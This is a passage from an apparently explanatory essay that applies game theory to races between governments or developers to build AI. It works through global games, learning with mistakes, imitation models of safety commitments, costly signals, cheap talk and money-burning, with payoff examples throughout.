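At C = 3, these are the usual payoffs. If C is below 2, racing is better whatever the rival does, and if C is above 5, restraint is better. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt and the required confidence is (5 − C)/3.

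Each government estimates C separately, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. All errors within that range are equally likely, and beforehand the governments had no reason to favour one value of C over another. A government whose estimate is below 2 races. If a government's estimate is 2.1, there is a one-in-eight chance that its rival's estimate is below 2, in which case the rival will race. The government can be at most 87.5 percent confident that its rival will hold back, but at that estimate it needs to be about 97 percent confident to hold back itself, so it races too.

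Once both governments know that either will race if its estimate is 2.1 or less, the same reasoning leads a government with a slightly higher estimate to race, and so on upwards. Restraint spreads downwards from high estimates in a similar way. A government with an estimate of 4.9 needs only about 3 percent confidence that its rival will show restraint to do the same. It has more than that, because there is a one-in-eight chance that the rival's estimate is above 5.

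Racing spreads up from low estimates and restraint spreads down from high ones until they meet at 3.5. Suppose racing has spread up to some estimate k. A government whose estimate is exactly k knows that its rival's is equally likely to be lower or higher, since its own error could have gone either way. Any government with an estimate below k races, so the rival has at most an even chance of restraining. The government therefore races if it needs to be more than 50% confident of the rival's restraint before restraining itself, which is the case for every k below 3.5. By the same logic, restraint spreads down to 3.5 from above. The only rule left is to race if the estimate is below 3.5 and restrain if it is above.

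At a true cost of 3, both governments race, even though each knows that the game is a stag hunt and that its rival knows this too. A government with an estimate of 3 knows only that its rival's estimate is at least 2.8. A rival with an estimate of 2.8 would think the government's estimate might be 2.6, and so on. Five steps lead down to 2, where racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Smaller errors make the chain longer, but it still ends at 2. Mutual restraint would be stable at any cost above 2, so between 2 and 3.5 the governments race although both would have kept an agreement not to.

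Governments can reach the same result without following this chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that a much cruder procedure gives the same answer. A government estimates the cost, treats its rival's choice as a coin toss, and does whatever is better on average. Gold and Colman object to assuming that a rival is equally likely to do either, because a rival who reasons the same way will not choose at random. They are right about the belief, since a government with an estimate of 3 and errors this small can be certain that its rival will race. The even chance is accurate only for a government exactly at the threshold, but that is enough to determine the threshold and therefore what every other government does.

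By the same reasoning, restraint becomes harder as the number of players grows. Van Damme describes a stag hunt with n players in which cooperation earns 1 if everyone cooperates and nothing otherwise, while the safe action always earns a fixed amount. If players are slightly uncertain about that amount, each should cooperate only if the safe action earns less than 1/n. Two states would therefore cooperate if the safe payoff were below 1/2, but five would do so only if it were below 1/5.

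### When restraint is never safe

Restraint spread downward from governments that would restrain whatever their rival did, but an AI race may have no such governments. If a catastrophe harms a restrained state as much as a racing one, as in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, the payoff from restraining alone is 3 − C instead of 0, and racing remains the better reply to a racing rival however large C is.

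Racing still spreads upwards from C = 2. To restrain, a government now needs confidence of at least 2/C that its rival will restrain too, so racing spreads until C reaches 4. Restraint does not spread downwards from high values of C, so the theory does not determine whether governments restrain or race above 4. When C is 10, a government needs only 20 percent confidence to restrain, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Small private errors can therefore rule out restraint when racing is risk-dominant, but they do not guarantee restraint when restraint is risk-dominant. That would require some level of danger at which a state would restrain even if it knew its rival was racing, which is possible if a second racer adds enough danger of its own.

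Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find the same imbalance in a model of war. In each period, two armed groups choose whether to keep the peace or attack, and any attack starts a conflict that ends the game. In the notation used here, R is the value of lasting peace, T the payoff from a surprise attack, P the payoff if both attack at once, and S the payoff from suffering a surprise attack. Mutual attack is always an equilibrium because P exceeds S.

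If the groups know the value of peace exactly, lasting peace is possible whenever R is at least T, whatever P and S are. If each group sees the value of peace with a slight error, peace between equals survives only if R − T is greater than P − S, which is the condition for peace to be risk-dominant. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent the predatory motive, and the gain from not being caught unprepared, P − S, the preemptive motive. The running example meets the first condition, since 5 is more than 4, but not the second, which would require R to be above 6.

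In the second test, weapons instead make every kind of conflict worse. Suppose that R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 before the groups arm. Peace survives slight uncertainty because R − T, which is 2, is greater than P − S, which is 1. Both groups then acquire weapons that lower T to 2, P to 0 and S to −4. A surprise attack is now less tempting, and with exact knowledge the weapons would make peace more secure. But R − T is now 3 and P − S is 4, so with slight uncertainty the groups fight. Each group has more to fear from waiting because the weapons do the most harm to the victim of a surprise attack.

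Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that the effect depends on the type of weapon. Guns can destabilise a peace that nuclear weapons would protect, because striking first gives little advantage when destruction is nearly total. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds that greater losses from conflict can make it either more or less likely. For AI, the comparable danger is a technology or policy that makes racing alone slightly less attractive and falling behind much worse.

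When payoffs are known exactly, unequal strength only increases the stronger group's temptation to attack. Under slight uncertainty, it can also support peace, because the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker one has little to gain from launching one. The weaker group must still be strong enough that an attacker gains nothing by attacking it. Similarly, late intervention by outsiders can help by limiting what the victim loses, although it also makes war less damaging for the attacker, which is harmful when payoffs are known exactly.

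These results apply to a war that starts at once and cannot be called off. An AI race builds up over years, so a state that sees its rival speed up may have time to respond, which would make S less risky.

### Separate estimates and shared ones

Governments do not know the cost of an AI catastrophe to within 0.1, and large errors create a different problem. In the version where a restrained state escapes the cost, the threshold is still 3.5. If C is 4 and each government's estimate has a standard error of 1, meaning that it falls within 1 of the truth about two times in three, each government restrains with a probability of 69 percent. If their errors are independent, both restrain only 48 percent of the time. In another 43 percent of cases, one restrains while the other races, and the restrained state gets 0. Better private estimates would prevent most of these mismatches, but if C were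 3, they would only make it more likely that both governments race.

Public information works differently because each government knows its rival has seen it too. Morris and Shin give players a public estimate as well as their private ones. Suppose a published report puts C at 3 with a standard error of 0.5, while each government's own estimate has a standard error of 0.25. A government that combines the two sensibly gives its own estimate four-fifths of the weight, but Morris and Shin's formulas imply that the report still raises the threshold for restraint from 3.5 to about 4.7. A report that put C at 4 would instead lower it to about 2.3.

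The report has this much influence because it changes what a government expects its rival to believe. A government whose combined estimate is 4.7 must have had a private estimate of about 5.1, far above the published figure. It should suspect that its own estimate was too high by chance and that its rival's was lower. It therefore gives the rival only about a 10 percent chance of restraining. Without public information, a government at the threshold would give its rival a 50 percent chance.

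A sufficiently precise public estimate of the cost makes both equilibria possible again. If the public estimate has a standard error of 0.5, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only when the standard errors of the governments' own estimates are below about 0.28. If the public estimate's standard error is 0.25, theirs must be below about 0.07. As the public estimate becomes more precise, the governments come close to common knowledge of the cost, and both equilibria become possible for any published cost between 2 and 5.

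A joint assessment of AI risk could therefore help or do harm. At a published cost of 3, the moderately precise report described above makes restraint less likely. If the report's error were 0.3 and the governments' own errors were 0.5, mutual restraint would again be an equilibrium, alongside mutual racing, but the governments would still need some reason to expect restraint from each other. They could also pool their private estimates if neither had a motive to misreport. A policy adopted in public can also be a signal that both sides see.

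How far this applies to real governments depends on where their estimates come from. If both rely on the same published research and experts, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake acts much more like public information than like private error. Public information can also arise during the game. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists this among the criticisms of the theory and gives market prices as the example. It also lists the complaint that nobody knows what the private and public signals correspond to in real life.

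Governments also have more than two options, since they can develop AI at many speeds. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2000) prove that small private errors still select a single outcome with more players and more actions, provided that a player gains more from a higher action when others choose higher ones. But the outcome selected may depend on the exact pattern of the errors, so in a race with several possible speeds, knowing the payoffs and that the errors are small may not be enough to predict the outcome.

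## Where do learning and imitation lead, and do signals change it?

Players can also reach an equilibrium without reasoning about each other's reasoning. A government might watch what its rival does, adjust its expectations and choose whichever action looks better, or it might copy a policy that has worked for someone else. In a stag hunt, either process ends in mutual restraint or mutual racing, depending on where it starts.

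*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes two players who each hold a belief about how likely the other is to cooperate. Each chooses the better action given that belief, then raises or lowers it after seeing what the other did. In the running example, two governments that both start with a belief above two-thirds will restrain, see each other restrain and become more confident. Two that start below it will race, and each will confirm the other's suspicion. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process leads to it, and the required confidence q* is the border between the two basins.

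If one government starts above the border and the other below it, the result depends on who changes course first. Suppose each government's new belief is a weighted average, with nine-tenths of the weight on its old belief and one-tenth on its latest observation. A government that starts at 0.7 restrains, sees its rival race and drops to 0.63, which is below the border. A rival that started at 0.6 has risen only to 0.64, so both race from then on. If the first government had started at 0.9, it would have restrained for two rounds, raising its rival's belief to 0.676, and both would have restrained from then on. If every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely, one-ninth of the pairs are certain to lead to restraint, four-ninths are certain to lead to racing, and the result for the rest depends on the learning rule.

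Peysakhovich and Lerer tested whether they could improve these odds by making a single learner prosocial, so that it maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and its partner's. In the running example, a state that gives its rival's payoff a weight of one-eighth needs to be only 50 percent confident that its rival will restrain before it does so itself, and a weight of one-quarter lowers that threshold to one-third. At equal weights, it restrains if there is any chance that its rival will, and a rival that learns from experience eventually follows. In simulations with two players, one prosocial learner produced cooperation almost as reliably as two. In groups of five where everyone played everyone else, even several prosocial learners sometimes made no difference. A prosocial state also does badly against a slow learner, because it gets 0 instead of 2 in each round that it restrains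 alone.

The border is the same in a large population whose members copy whoever earns more. Restraint spreads when more than two-thirds of the members show it and dies out when fewer do.

### When players sometimes make mistakes

A learning process without mistakes never leaves an equilibrium once it gets there. Two papers add occasional mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a population that moves towards whatever strategy is succeeding, while some members change strategy at random. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players know only part of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to it and occasionally make a mistake. However rare mistakes are, enough of them will eventually coincide to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. Over the long run, the population spends most of its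 time in whichever equilibrium is harder to leave.

Suppose that ten states play the running example with one another, and that in each period every state chooses the best reply to the mix of actions in the period before. If seven or more of the ten restrained, all ten now restrain. If six or fewer did, all ten race. Four states must therefore race by mistake in the same period to break up mutual restraint, while seven must restrain by mistake to break up mutual racing. If each state errs independently with probability ε, the chance of four mistakes at once shrinks roughly in proportion to ε⁴ and the chance of seven in proportion to ε⁷. The average waits are:

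| Chance that a state errs in a period | Periods until mutual restraint breaks up | Periods until mutual racing breaks up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 110,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 860 billion |

The ten states spend about one period in 1,400 in mutual restraint when the mistake rate is 10 percent, and about one in 1.7 million when it is 1 percent. Mutual racing is the only stochastically stable outcome here, meaning the only one whose long-run share of periods does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate does.

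The border between the basins is at q*, so in a large population, leaving mutual restraint takes simultaneous mistakes by a third of the players, while leaving mutual racing takes mistakes by two-thirds. In symmetric games with two actions, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, here mutual racing, because it has the larger basin and takes more mistakes to leave. Carlsson and van Damme found that the risk-dominant equilibrium is also selected when players are highly rational but slightly misinformed, whereas the players here hardly reason at all.

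The long-run outcome can take too long to arrive to matter, though. If the ten states reconsidered their policies once a month and erred 1 percent of the time, mutual restraint would last about 42,000 years on average. With a hundred states, ending restraint would take 34 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait would exceed 10⁴¹ periods. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines how people play.

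Ellison finds that mistakes can matter much sooner when players interact only with a few neighbours. In a version of the running example, the hundred states form a circle and each responds only to the state on either side. A state with one racing neighbour and one restrained neighbour races, because half its neighbours are restrained and restraint requires two-thirds. If two adjacent states race by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the states next to them start racing too. Racing then spreads around the circle by one state in each direction per period. At a 1 percent mistake rate, such a pair appears about once in a hundred periods. A pair of restrained states in a racing circle cannot spread restraint, because each still has a racing neighbour.

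The laboratory experiment in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) fits this pattern. Fixed groups of three settled on the payoff-dominant outcome, while neighbours on a circle settled on the risk-dominant one. According to *Building Stable Conventions*, theorists have since shown that risk-dominant play is stochastically stable on any network if all mistakes are equally likely.

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) disputes that proviso. The usual justification for random changes of strategy is that players experiment, but players who already earn the highest payoff have little reason to. Suppose that in the group of ten, states make mistakes 1 percent of the time when most of the others race, but only 0.01 percent of the time when at least seven restrain. The four mistakes needed to end mutual restraint are now less likely than the seven needed to end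 mutual racing, so the group spends about 98 percent of its time in mutual restraint.

In general, if the mistake rate is ε during racing and εᵃ during restraint, mutual restraint is stochastically stable for ten states when 4a > 7. Making mistakes ten times rarer during restraint would not change the limit, because the ratio between the two rates would stay fixed as both fall. Bergin and Lipman prove that, with a suitable choice of small mistake rates, any equilibrium that is stable without mistakes can be the long-run outcome. They conclude that the prediction is of little use without an explanation of why mistakes happen.

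For governments, such an account could favour either restraint or racing. A government content with mutual restraint may see no reason to experiment, as Bergin and Lipman suggest. But it could also slip into racing through a secret programme or a company that breaks the rules, whereas it could hardly stop racing by accident. If racing by mistake is the more common error, restraint is even more fragile than it would be with equal mistake rates.

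### Learning between two states

With only two states, counting mistakes does not favour either equilibrium, because one mistake may be enough to end either. Whether both states are restrained or both are racing, if one switches by mistake, the other's best reply is to switch too. The equilibria differ only in how much the mistaken state loses, which is 1 point for racing against a restrained rival and 2 points for restraining against a racing one.

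Log-linear learning takes this cost into account. At each step, one of the two states, chosen at random, reconsiders its policy. Given its rival's current action, it chooses each of its own actions with probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times that action's payoff. β measures how closely choices follow payoffs. When β is 0, the state is equally likely to choose either action, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the better one.

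Against a restrained rival, restraint earns 5 and racing earns 4, so a state is e^β times as likely to restrain as to race. Against a racing rival, racing earns 2 and restraint earns 0, so a state is e^(2β) times as likely to race as to restrain. In the long run, moves between two neighbouring outcomes are equally frequent in each direction. Mutual restraint is therefore e^β times as common as the outcome in which only the first state races, and mutual racing is e^(2β) times as common as that outcome. The odds of mutual racing over mutual restraint are then e^(2β)/e^β = e^β.

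At β = 1, the odds of mutual racing over mutual restraint are about 2.7 to 1. The two states spend 61 percent of the time in mutual racing, 22 percent in mutual restraint, and the rest with one racing while the other restrains. At β = 5, the odds rise to about 148 to 1. The more carefully states choose (the higher β is), the more common mutual racing becomes, even though it is the worse outcome, because a careful state rarely restrains even once while its rival is racing.

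For other payoffs, the odds are e to the power β[(P − S) − (R − T)], so the risk-dominant equilibrium is again the more common one. Raising R from 5 to 6 makes the odds even at every value of β, and raising it to 7 reverses them.

At β = 5, two restrained states take about 300 steps on average to reach mutual racing, while two racing states take about 44,000 to reach mutual restraint. If a step took a month, that would be 25 years and 3,700 years. A race to build AGI could be over in less than 25 years, so where two states start may matter more than the long-run odds. States that learn this way are also short-sighted, so they never show restraint to get a rival to do the same, as a government that thought a few moves ahead might.

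Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, ask what happens when learners care about risk. Their main model is a population in which players meet at random, so no one knows what the next opponent will do. Instead of its average, a player values an uncertain payoff X at (1/θ) ln E[e^(θX)], where E stands for the average. A positive θ gives extra weight to good results, which makes the player risk-seeking, and a negative θ makes it risk-averse. The required confidence becomes

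(e^(θP) − e^(θS)) / ((e^(θR) − e^(θT)) + (e^(θP) − e^(θS))).

In the running example, this value approaches two-thirds as θ approaches zero. It rises to 0.8 at θ = −0.2 and falls to one half at about θ = 0.2. A player with θ = 0.2 has a moderate taste for risk and would value a coin toss between 0 and 5 at 3.1 instead of 2.5. If players are any more risk-seeking than that, mutual restraint becomes the stochastically stable outcome in a large population where all mistakes are equally likely. If mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are rarer, as in log-linear learning, the switch happens at about θ = 0.3. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a switching point exists in every symmetric two-action game where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case.

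Caution therefore favours racing in this model, because a state that races gets at least 2, while one that restrains may get 0. But an AI race involves risks besides the rival's choice. Suppose the payoff of 2 for mutual racing is the average of a 90 percent chance of 4 and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −16. A state with θ = −0.2 would value that gamble at about −5, so it would rather restrain alone for a certain 0. Restraint would not guarantee 0, however, if the rival's racing exposed the state to the same catastrophe. Attitudes to risk make no difference when two states respond only to each other's current action, since neither is uncertain about it.

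### An AI race among imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies these methods to AI. Two developers, which may be companies or countries, race to achieve "AI supremacy" in some field. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost, or ignores them and works s times as fast. The developers share a small market benefit in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that ignores safety throughout has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The model has a population of 100 developers who race in pairs, tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random.

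The payoff matrix is simple if the race is short and the prize is large enough to far outweigh everything else. Let 1 be what each developer earns per round when both are safe. A safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race and gets about 0. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, and wins it s times as fast, but keeps it only if there is no disaster, so it gets 2s(1 − p). Two unsafe developers share the prize and get s(1 − p) each.

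Han and colleagues derive two boundaries. Mutual safety gives a higher payoff than mutual recklessness when p is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), the point where safety becomes risk-dominant. In the "dilemma zone" between these boundaries, developers would all get higher payoffs by being safe, but they learn to be unsafe.

The payoffs imply a third boundary inside that zone. Mutual safety is an equilibrium only if 1 is greater than 2s(1 − p), so the stag hunt begins at p = 1 − 1/(2s). For s = 1.5, meaning that ignoring safety makes a developer 50 percent faster, the ranges are:

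| Probability of disaster | Game | What imitation favours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Racing is better for each and for both | Racing |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt, racing risk-dominant | Racing |
| Above 0.78 | Stag hunt, restraint risk-dominant | Restraint |

At a probability of about 0.73, the payoffs are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the same as in the running example but divided by five. The range in which both sides could sustain restraint but imitation leads them away from it is only 11 percentage points wide. In most of the dilemma zone, developers face a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone would not help. Above 0.78, imitation favours restraint in the long run, but a population that starts out racing may take a long time to adopt it.

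These probabilities of disaster are far higher than most people would accept for any technology. They come from the assumption that a developer loses no more than its winnings in a disaster. If both developers also lost ten times what each earns per round from mutual safety, whichever of them caused the disaster, the stag hunt would begin at a probability of about 15 percent, and restraint would become risk-dominant at about 24 percent.

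Han and colleagues also allow a developer to start safe and then copy its rival's last move. This kind of conditional restraint helped a lot in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, but it changes nothing in a short race in this model. An unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round, and the developer that copies it never catches up. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows, because it is more likely that at least one of them will ignore safety and win.

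When supremacy is far off, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, and safe strategies usually take over. In the model, more risk-taking would then raise welfare if disaster is unlikely. But welfare here means the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

Letting safe developers punish unsafe ones can change the outcome. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models punishment as something that slows both the unsafe rival and the punisher. If punishment stops both, neither wins the prize, so an unsafe developer gains nothing by exploiting a safe one. Safety is then risk-dominant wherever mutual safety has a higher payoff than mutual recklessness. That covers the whole dilemma zone, including the part that was a prisoner's dilemma without punishment. Below the zone,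 though, the same punishment can suppress risk-taking that is beneficial in the model.

### The secret handshake

So far, no player has been able to tell in advance whether another will restrain. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) shows that a visible signal can make a large difference, even if it has no prior meaning and sending it does not lower the sender's payoff. In a population where everyone races, a few newcomers might start to send a signal that nobody has used before. They would restrain when they meet someone who also sends it and race against everyone else.

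In the running example, a newcomer gets 5 against another newcomer and 2 against an ordinary racer, which is the same as ordinary racers get from each other. Newcomers therefore earn more than ordinary racers however few they are, and their strategy spreads until everyone restrains. Robson called the signal a "secret handshake". It works because its users avoid the risk that makes mutual racing so hard to leave, which is restraining alone against an ordinary racer.

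A racer could learn the handshake, but mimicry fails in a stag hunt. When nearly everyone uses the handshake honestly, a mimic who gives the signal and then races gets 4, while an honest user gets 5. In a prisoner's dilemma with T raised to 6, the mimic would get 6, and mimics would spread until the signal was useless.

However, mimicry fails in the stag hunt only if mimics are fairly rare. Honest users and mimics play the original stag hunt with each other, so honest users do better only if they make up more than two-thirds of those who send the signal, the same threshold that previously applied to the whole population. A new signal can start with only honest users, but a signal that racers already use, such as a general declaration in favour of safe AI, may start below this threshold.

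Suppose next that sending the signal reduces the sender's payoff by k each time. If its users make up a share x of the population and there are no mimics, they earn 5x + 2(1 − x) − k, or 2 + 3x − k, while everyone else earns 2. The signal spreads only if 3x is greater than k, so its users must already make up more than k/3 of the population. That threshold is 10 percent when k is 0.3 and a third when k is 1. When k is 3 or more, the signal can never spread.

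This is still a much lower threshold than the two-thirds that unconditional restraint requires. In the group of ten racing states, seven had to restrain by mistake before the others would follow. If a signal costs 0.3, two states that adopt the whole strategy at once are enough, because each then expects a payoff of 2.3, compared with 2 for a racer. Once all ten use the signal, four mimics would be enough to undo their restraint. The cost does not keep mimics out, because they bear it too. A cost can reveal something about the sender only if it is higher for some senders than for others, which is how signals work between reasoning players with different preferences.

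### Costly signals and cooperation

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulate 1,800 agents whose signals and responses to signals evolve together. Each of the 100 possible signals has a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. An agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for which signals it responds to by cooperating. Agents meet in random pairs, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit both traits with occasional mutations.

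In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives but remains less common than defection. A rare signal can attract cooperation until defectors start using it too. It then loses its value, and another signal gains the advantage. In the stag hunt, nearly everyone ends up cooperating, and the population settles on a few low-cost signals. How common a signal becomes depends more on its net payoff than on its cost. High-cost signals can survive if they attract enough cooperation, but their cost is not why others respond to them.

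The stag hunt result is weaker evidence for signals than it looks. The payoffs are R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a required confidence of one-third, so cooperation was already risk-dominant. If agents responded to signals at random, half of their responses would be cooperative, which is enough to start the population in the basin that leads to cooperation. In the simplified equations that Abolhasani and colleagues use to explain the result, cooperation grows whenever its average level is above one-third, whatever the signals are. With the running example's payoffs, that threshold would be two-thirds. The simulation therefore supports the idea that signals can accompany a move to cooperation, but it does not test whether they can bring about cooperation when learning favours racing.

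Abolhasani and colleagues also let the game vary, so that some pairs face a stag hunt and others a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is nearly complete when stag hunts are common and declines gradually as prisoner's dilemmas become more frequent. It persists better on a grid where agents interact only with their four nearest neighbours. This partly eases the worry that nobody knows which of the two games states are playing over AI, because in this model at least, an occasional prisoner's dilemma does not destroy the cooperation that stag hunts support.

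### Commitments with penalties

The handshake also appears, in a more formal version, in a model of agreements between AI developers. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, return to the short race and let the two developers make a pact to be safe before it begins. The pact takes effect only if both agree, and joining it may carry a cost in every round. Developers can follow five strategies:

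- join, be safe if the pact takes effect and otherwise race, but never punish;
- do the same, and also punish a partner who breaks the pact;
- join and then race anyway;
- stay out and race;
- stay out and be safe regardless.

The first two are conditional, like the secret handshake, because these developers restrain themselves only with others who have joined. A developer that joins and then races corresponds to the mimic. In most of the dilemma zone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a mimic does better than an honest partner, so a pact without penalties would fail.

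A penalty reduces the cheat's speed. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, an unsafe developer slows from 1.5 to 0.5 while the punisher slows from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind and loses the prize. In another, punishing brings the punisher to a complete stop, so the cheat can still win, but it takes about three times as long. Because the model counts payoffs per round, exploiting a partner now earns about 1 − p instead of 3(1 − p), which is always less than the 1 that honest partners earn. Even when punishing stops the punisher, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt between the developers who have joined and are willing to punish.

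Someone still has to punish cheats. A developer that joins and behaves well can avoid this burden by leaving enforcement to others, but if too many do this, cheats go unpunished. Han and colleagues therefore consider an outside institution that imposes the penalty. They find that, with either kind of enforcement, commitments increase safety in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone does. Developers who stay out may take risks without penalty, so the scheme also avoids suppressing risk-taking where the model counts it as beneficial. A regulator does not need to know in advance how dangerous the technology is, which helps if no one can estimate p.

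That freedom to stay out is harder to defend when a disaster would harm people who never joined the race. Enforcement is also harder between governments than between companies. Han and colleagues give the European Union and the United Nations as examples of an outside institution, but neither could easily slow a great power's AI programme. Rival governments would have to punish each other, which means detecting a breach and punishing it before the cheat finishes the race.

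## Can a message or a sacrifice change what a rival expects?

Suppose two governments have no one to impose a penalty for cheating. Each knows that the other has the payoffs of the running example and is unsure only about what the other will do. They can talk before they choose. If one says "we will restrain", should the other become more confident that it will?

The argument in Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), which later turned Harsanyi against payoff dominance, implies that a message should not change what a rival expects. In the running example, a state that means to race gains 2 points if its rival restrains, so it would promise restraint just as a state that means to keep its promise would. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

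Aumann rejected the usual description of an equilibrium as self-enforcing, which van Damme gives. A state that doubts whether its rival will keep to the equilibrium may have good reason to depart from it, and Aumann's argument implies that an agreement does nothing to remove that doubt.

### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of messages. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to do what they said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

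A promise of restraint in a stag hunt passes the first test, because a state whose rival restrains gets 5 by restraining and 4 by racing. It fails the second, because a state that plans to race would also like its rival to believe the promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise fails both tests. If two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both, because she does not want to send her friend to the wrong place.

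Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously, but they suspect that talk would still help a good deal in bringing about the better outcome. They concede that a rational player can always treat talk as noise. In practice, though, people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also lie less than game theory suggests they should.

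Even a modest reluctance to lie could make a promise of restraint informative. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to show restraint, and a rival that plans restraint would always promise it. If a rival that plans to race would always make the same promise, hearing it leaves the estimate at 60 percent. If a rival that plans to race would stay silent a quarter of the time instead of lying, the promise raises the estimate to 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, which is the confidence the state needs to show restraint itself.

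Aumann's argument also takes the speaker's intention as fixed. In a stag hunt, a state plans to race only because it expects its rival to race. If it expected the rival to believe its promise not to race, it would do better to keep the promise than to break it. It has no such reason to keep the promise if it expects the rival to disbelieve it. A shared belief that promises work is therefore self-fulfilling, and so is a shared belief that they are worthless.

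Farrell and Rabin compare the stag hunt to two firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. Each firm would want the other to agree even if it planned to cheat itself, yet antitrust law still discourages such conversations. They add that the proposal would become self-signalling if punishment left a cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never colluded. In the running example, a state gains 2 points by promising restraint and then racing, so it would have to lose more than 2 points later for its promise to be self-signalling.

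### Why the objection applies to AI races

The objection depends on T being larger than P. In Skyrms's version of the hunt the two are equal, so a hunter who plans to catch hare gains nothing by persuading the others to hunt deer. Experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) support the distinction, because agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one choice by their opponent.

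In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, T − P and P − S both equal g, the expected gain from a head start. This gain makes racing the best reply to a racing rival, and a state that plans to race gains the same amount by deceiving its rival into restraining. Aumann's objection therefore applies to every stag hunt the model can produce. A greater shared danger does not change this. With g = 2, a racing country gains 2 points if its rival restrains, whether the shared cost c is 3 or 5. The objection also applies to the short race that Han and colleagues modelled, where T is twice P.

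Abraham and colleagues call for ways to verify what countries are doing, rather than relying on promises, so that each country can credibly signal that it is cooperating.

### Giving something up

A state could also try to make its intention credible by a visible sacrifice, which game theorists call burning money. Suppose one state can publicly destroy something worth k points to it before both states choose whether to restrain or race. It loses k points whichever it then chooses. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) analyse games of this kind in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, and credit a similar example to van Damme's *Stable equilibria and forward induction* (1987).

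Let k be 2.5. A state that made the sacrifice and then raced would get at most 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. By racing without the sacrifice, it would get at least 2 whatever its rival did. A rival that sees the sacrifice can therefore conclude that the state will restrain, and its best reply is to restrain as well. The state that made the sacrifice ends up with 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual racing. Inferring what a player will do next from what it has just given up is called forward induction.

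A sacrifice that everyone made did not keep mimics out among players who imitate others. It can do so between players who reason about each other, because a state that plans to race has less to gain after making the sacrifice than one that plans to show restraint.

The sacrifice has to be larger than T − P, or a state might make it to deceive its rival. It also has to be smaller than R − P, the gain from escaping mutual racing. Both conditions can hold only if R exceeds T, so the method cannot work in a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, the lower limit is g and the upper limit is the shared cost, c. With g = 2, the sacrifice must be between 2 and 3 if c = 3, and between 2 and 5 if c = 5. The lower limit is demanding because the state must give up more than the whole expected gain from a head start.

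It is hard to find a real sacrifice that would change only the rival's beliefs and leave the payoffs alone. A government that closed a large data centre would lose something valuable, but it would also be slower if it later raced, which changes the payoffs. A payment into an international fund is closer to a pure example. Some of the money could even go to the rival, which would keep it whether or not it raced.

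### When the option to pay is enough

Sometimes the state does not have to sacrifice anything. Suppose the shared cost in the RAND model is 5, so that R = 6, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −1. A state that sacrifices 2.5 and restrains can count on 3.5, if its rival reasons as above. If it sacrificed nothing and raced, it would get at most 3. Sacrificing nothing therefore also shows that the state will restrain, so its rival restrains too and both get the full 6. This result still depends on one state having had the option to make the sacrifice.

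With the running example's payoffs, this second step fails. A state that pays 2.5 can count on only 2.5, while one that keeps its money and races might get 4, so a rival that sees no payment cannot tell whether the state plans to restrain or to race. A different payment would not help, because any payment large enough to convince the rival leaves the state with less than 3, which is below 4. A state that expects mutual racing could still benefit from paying, because it could get 2.5 instead of 2.

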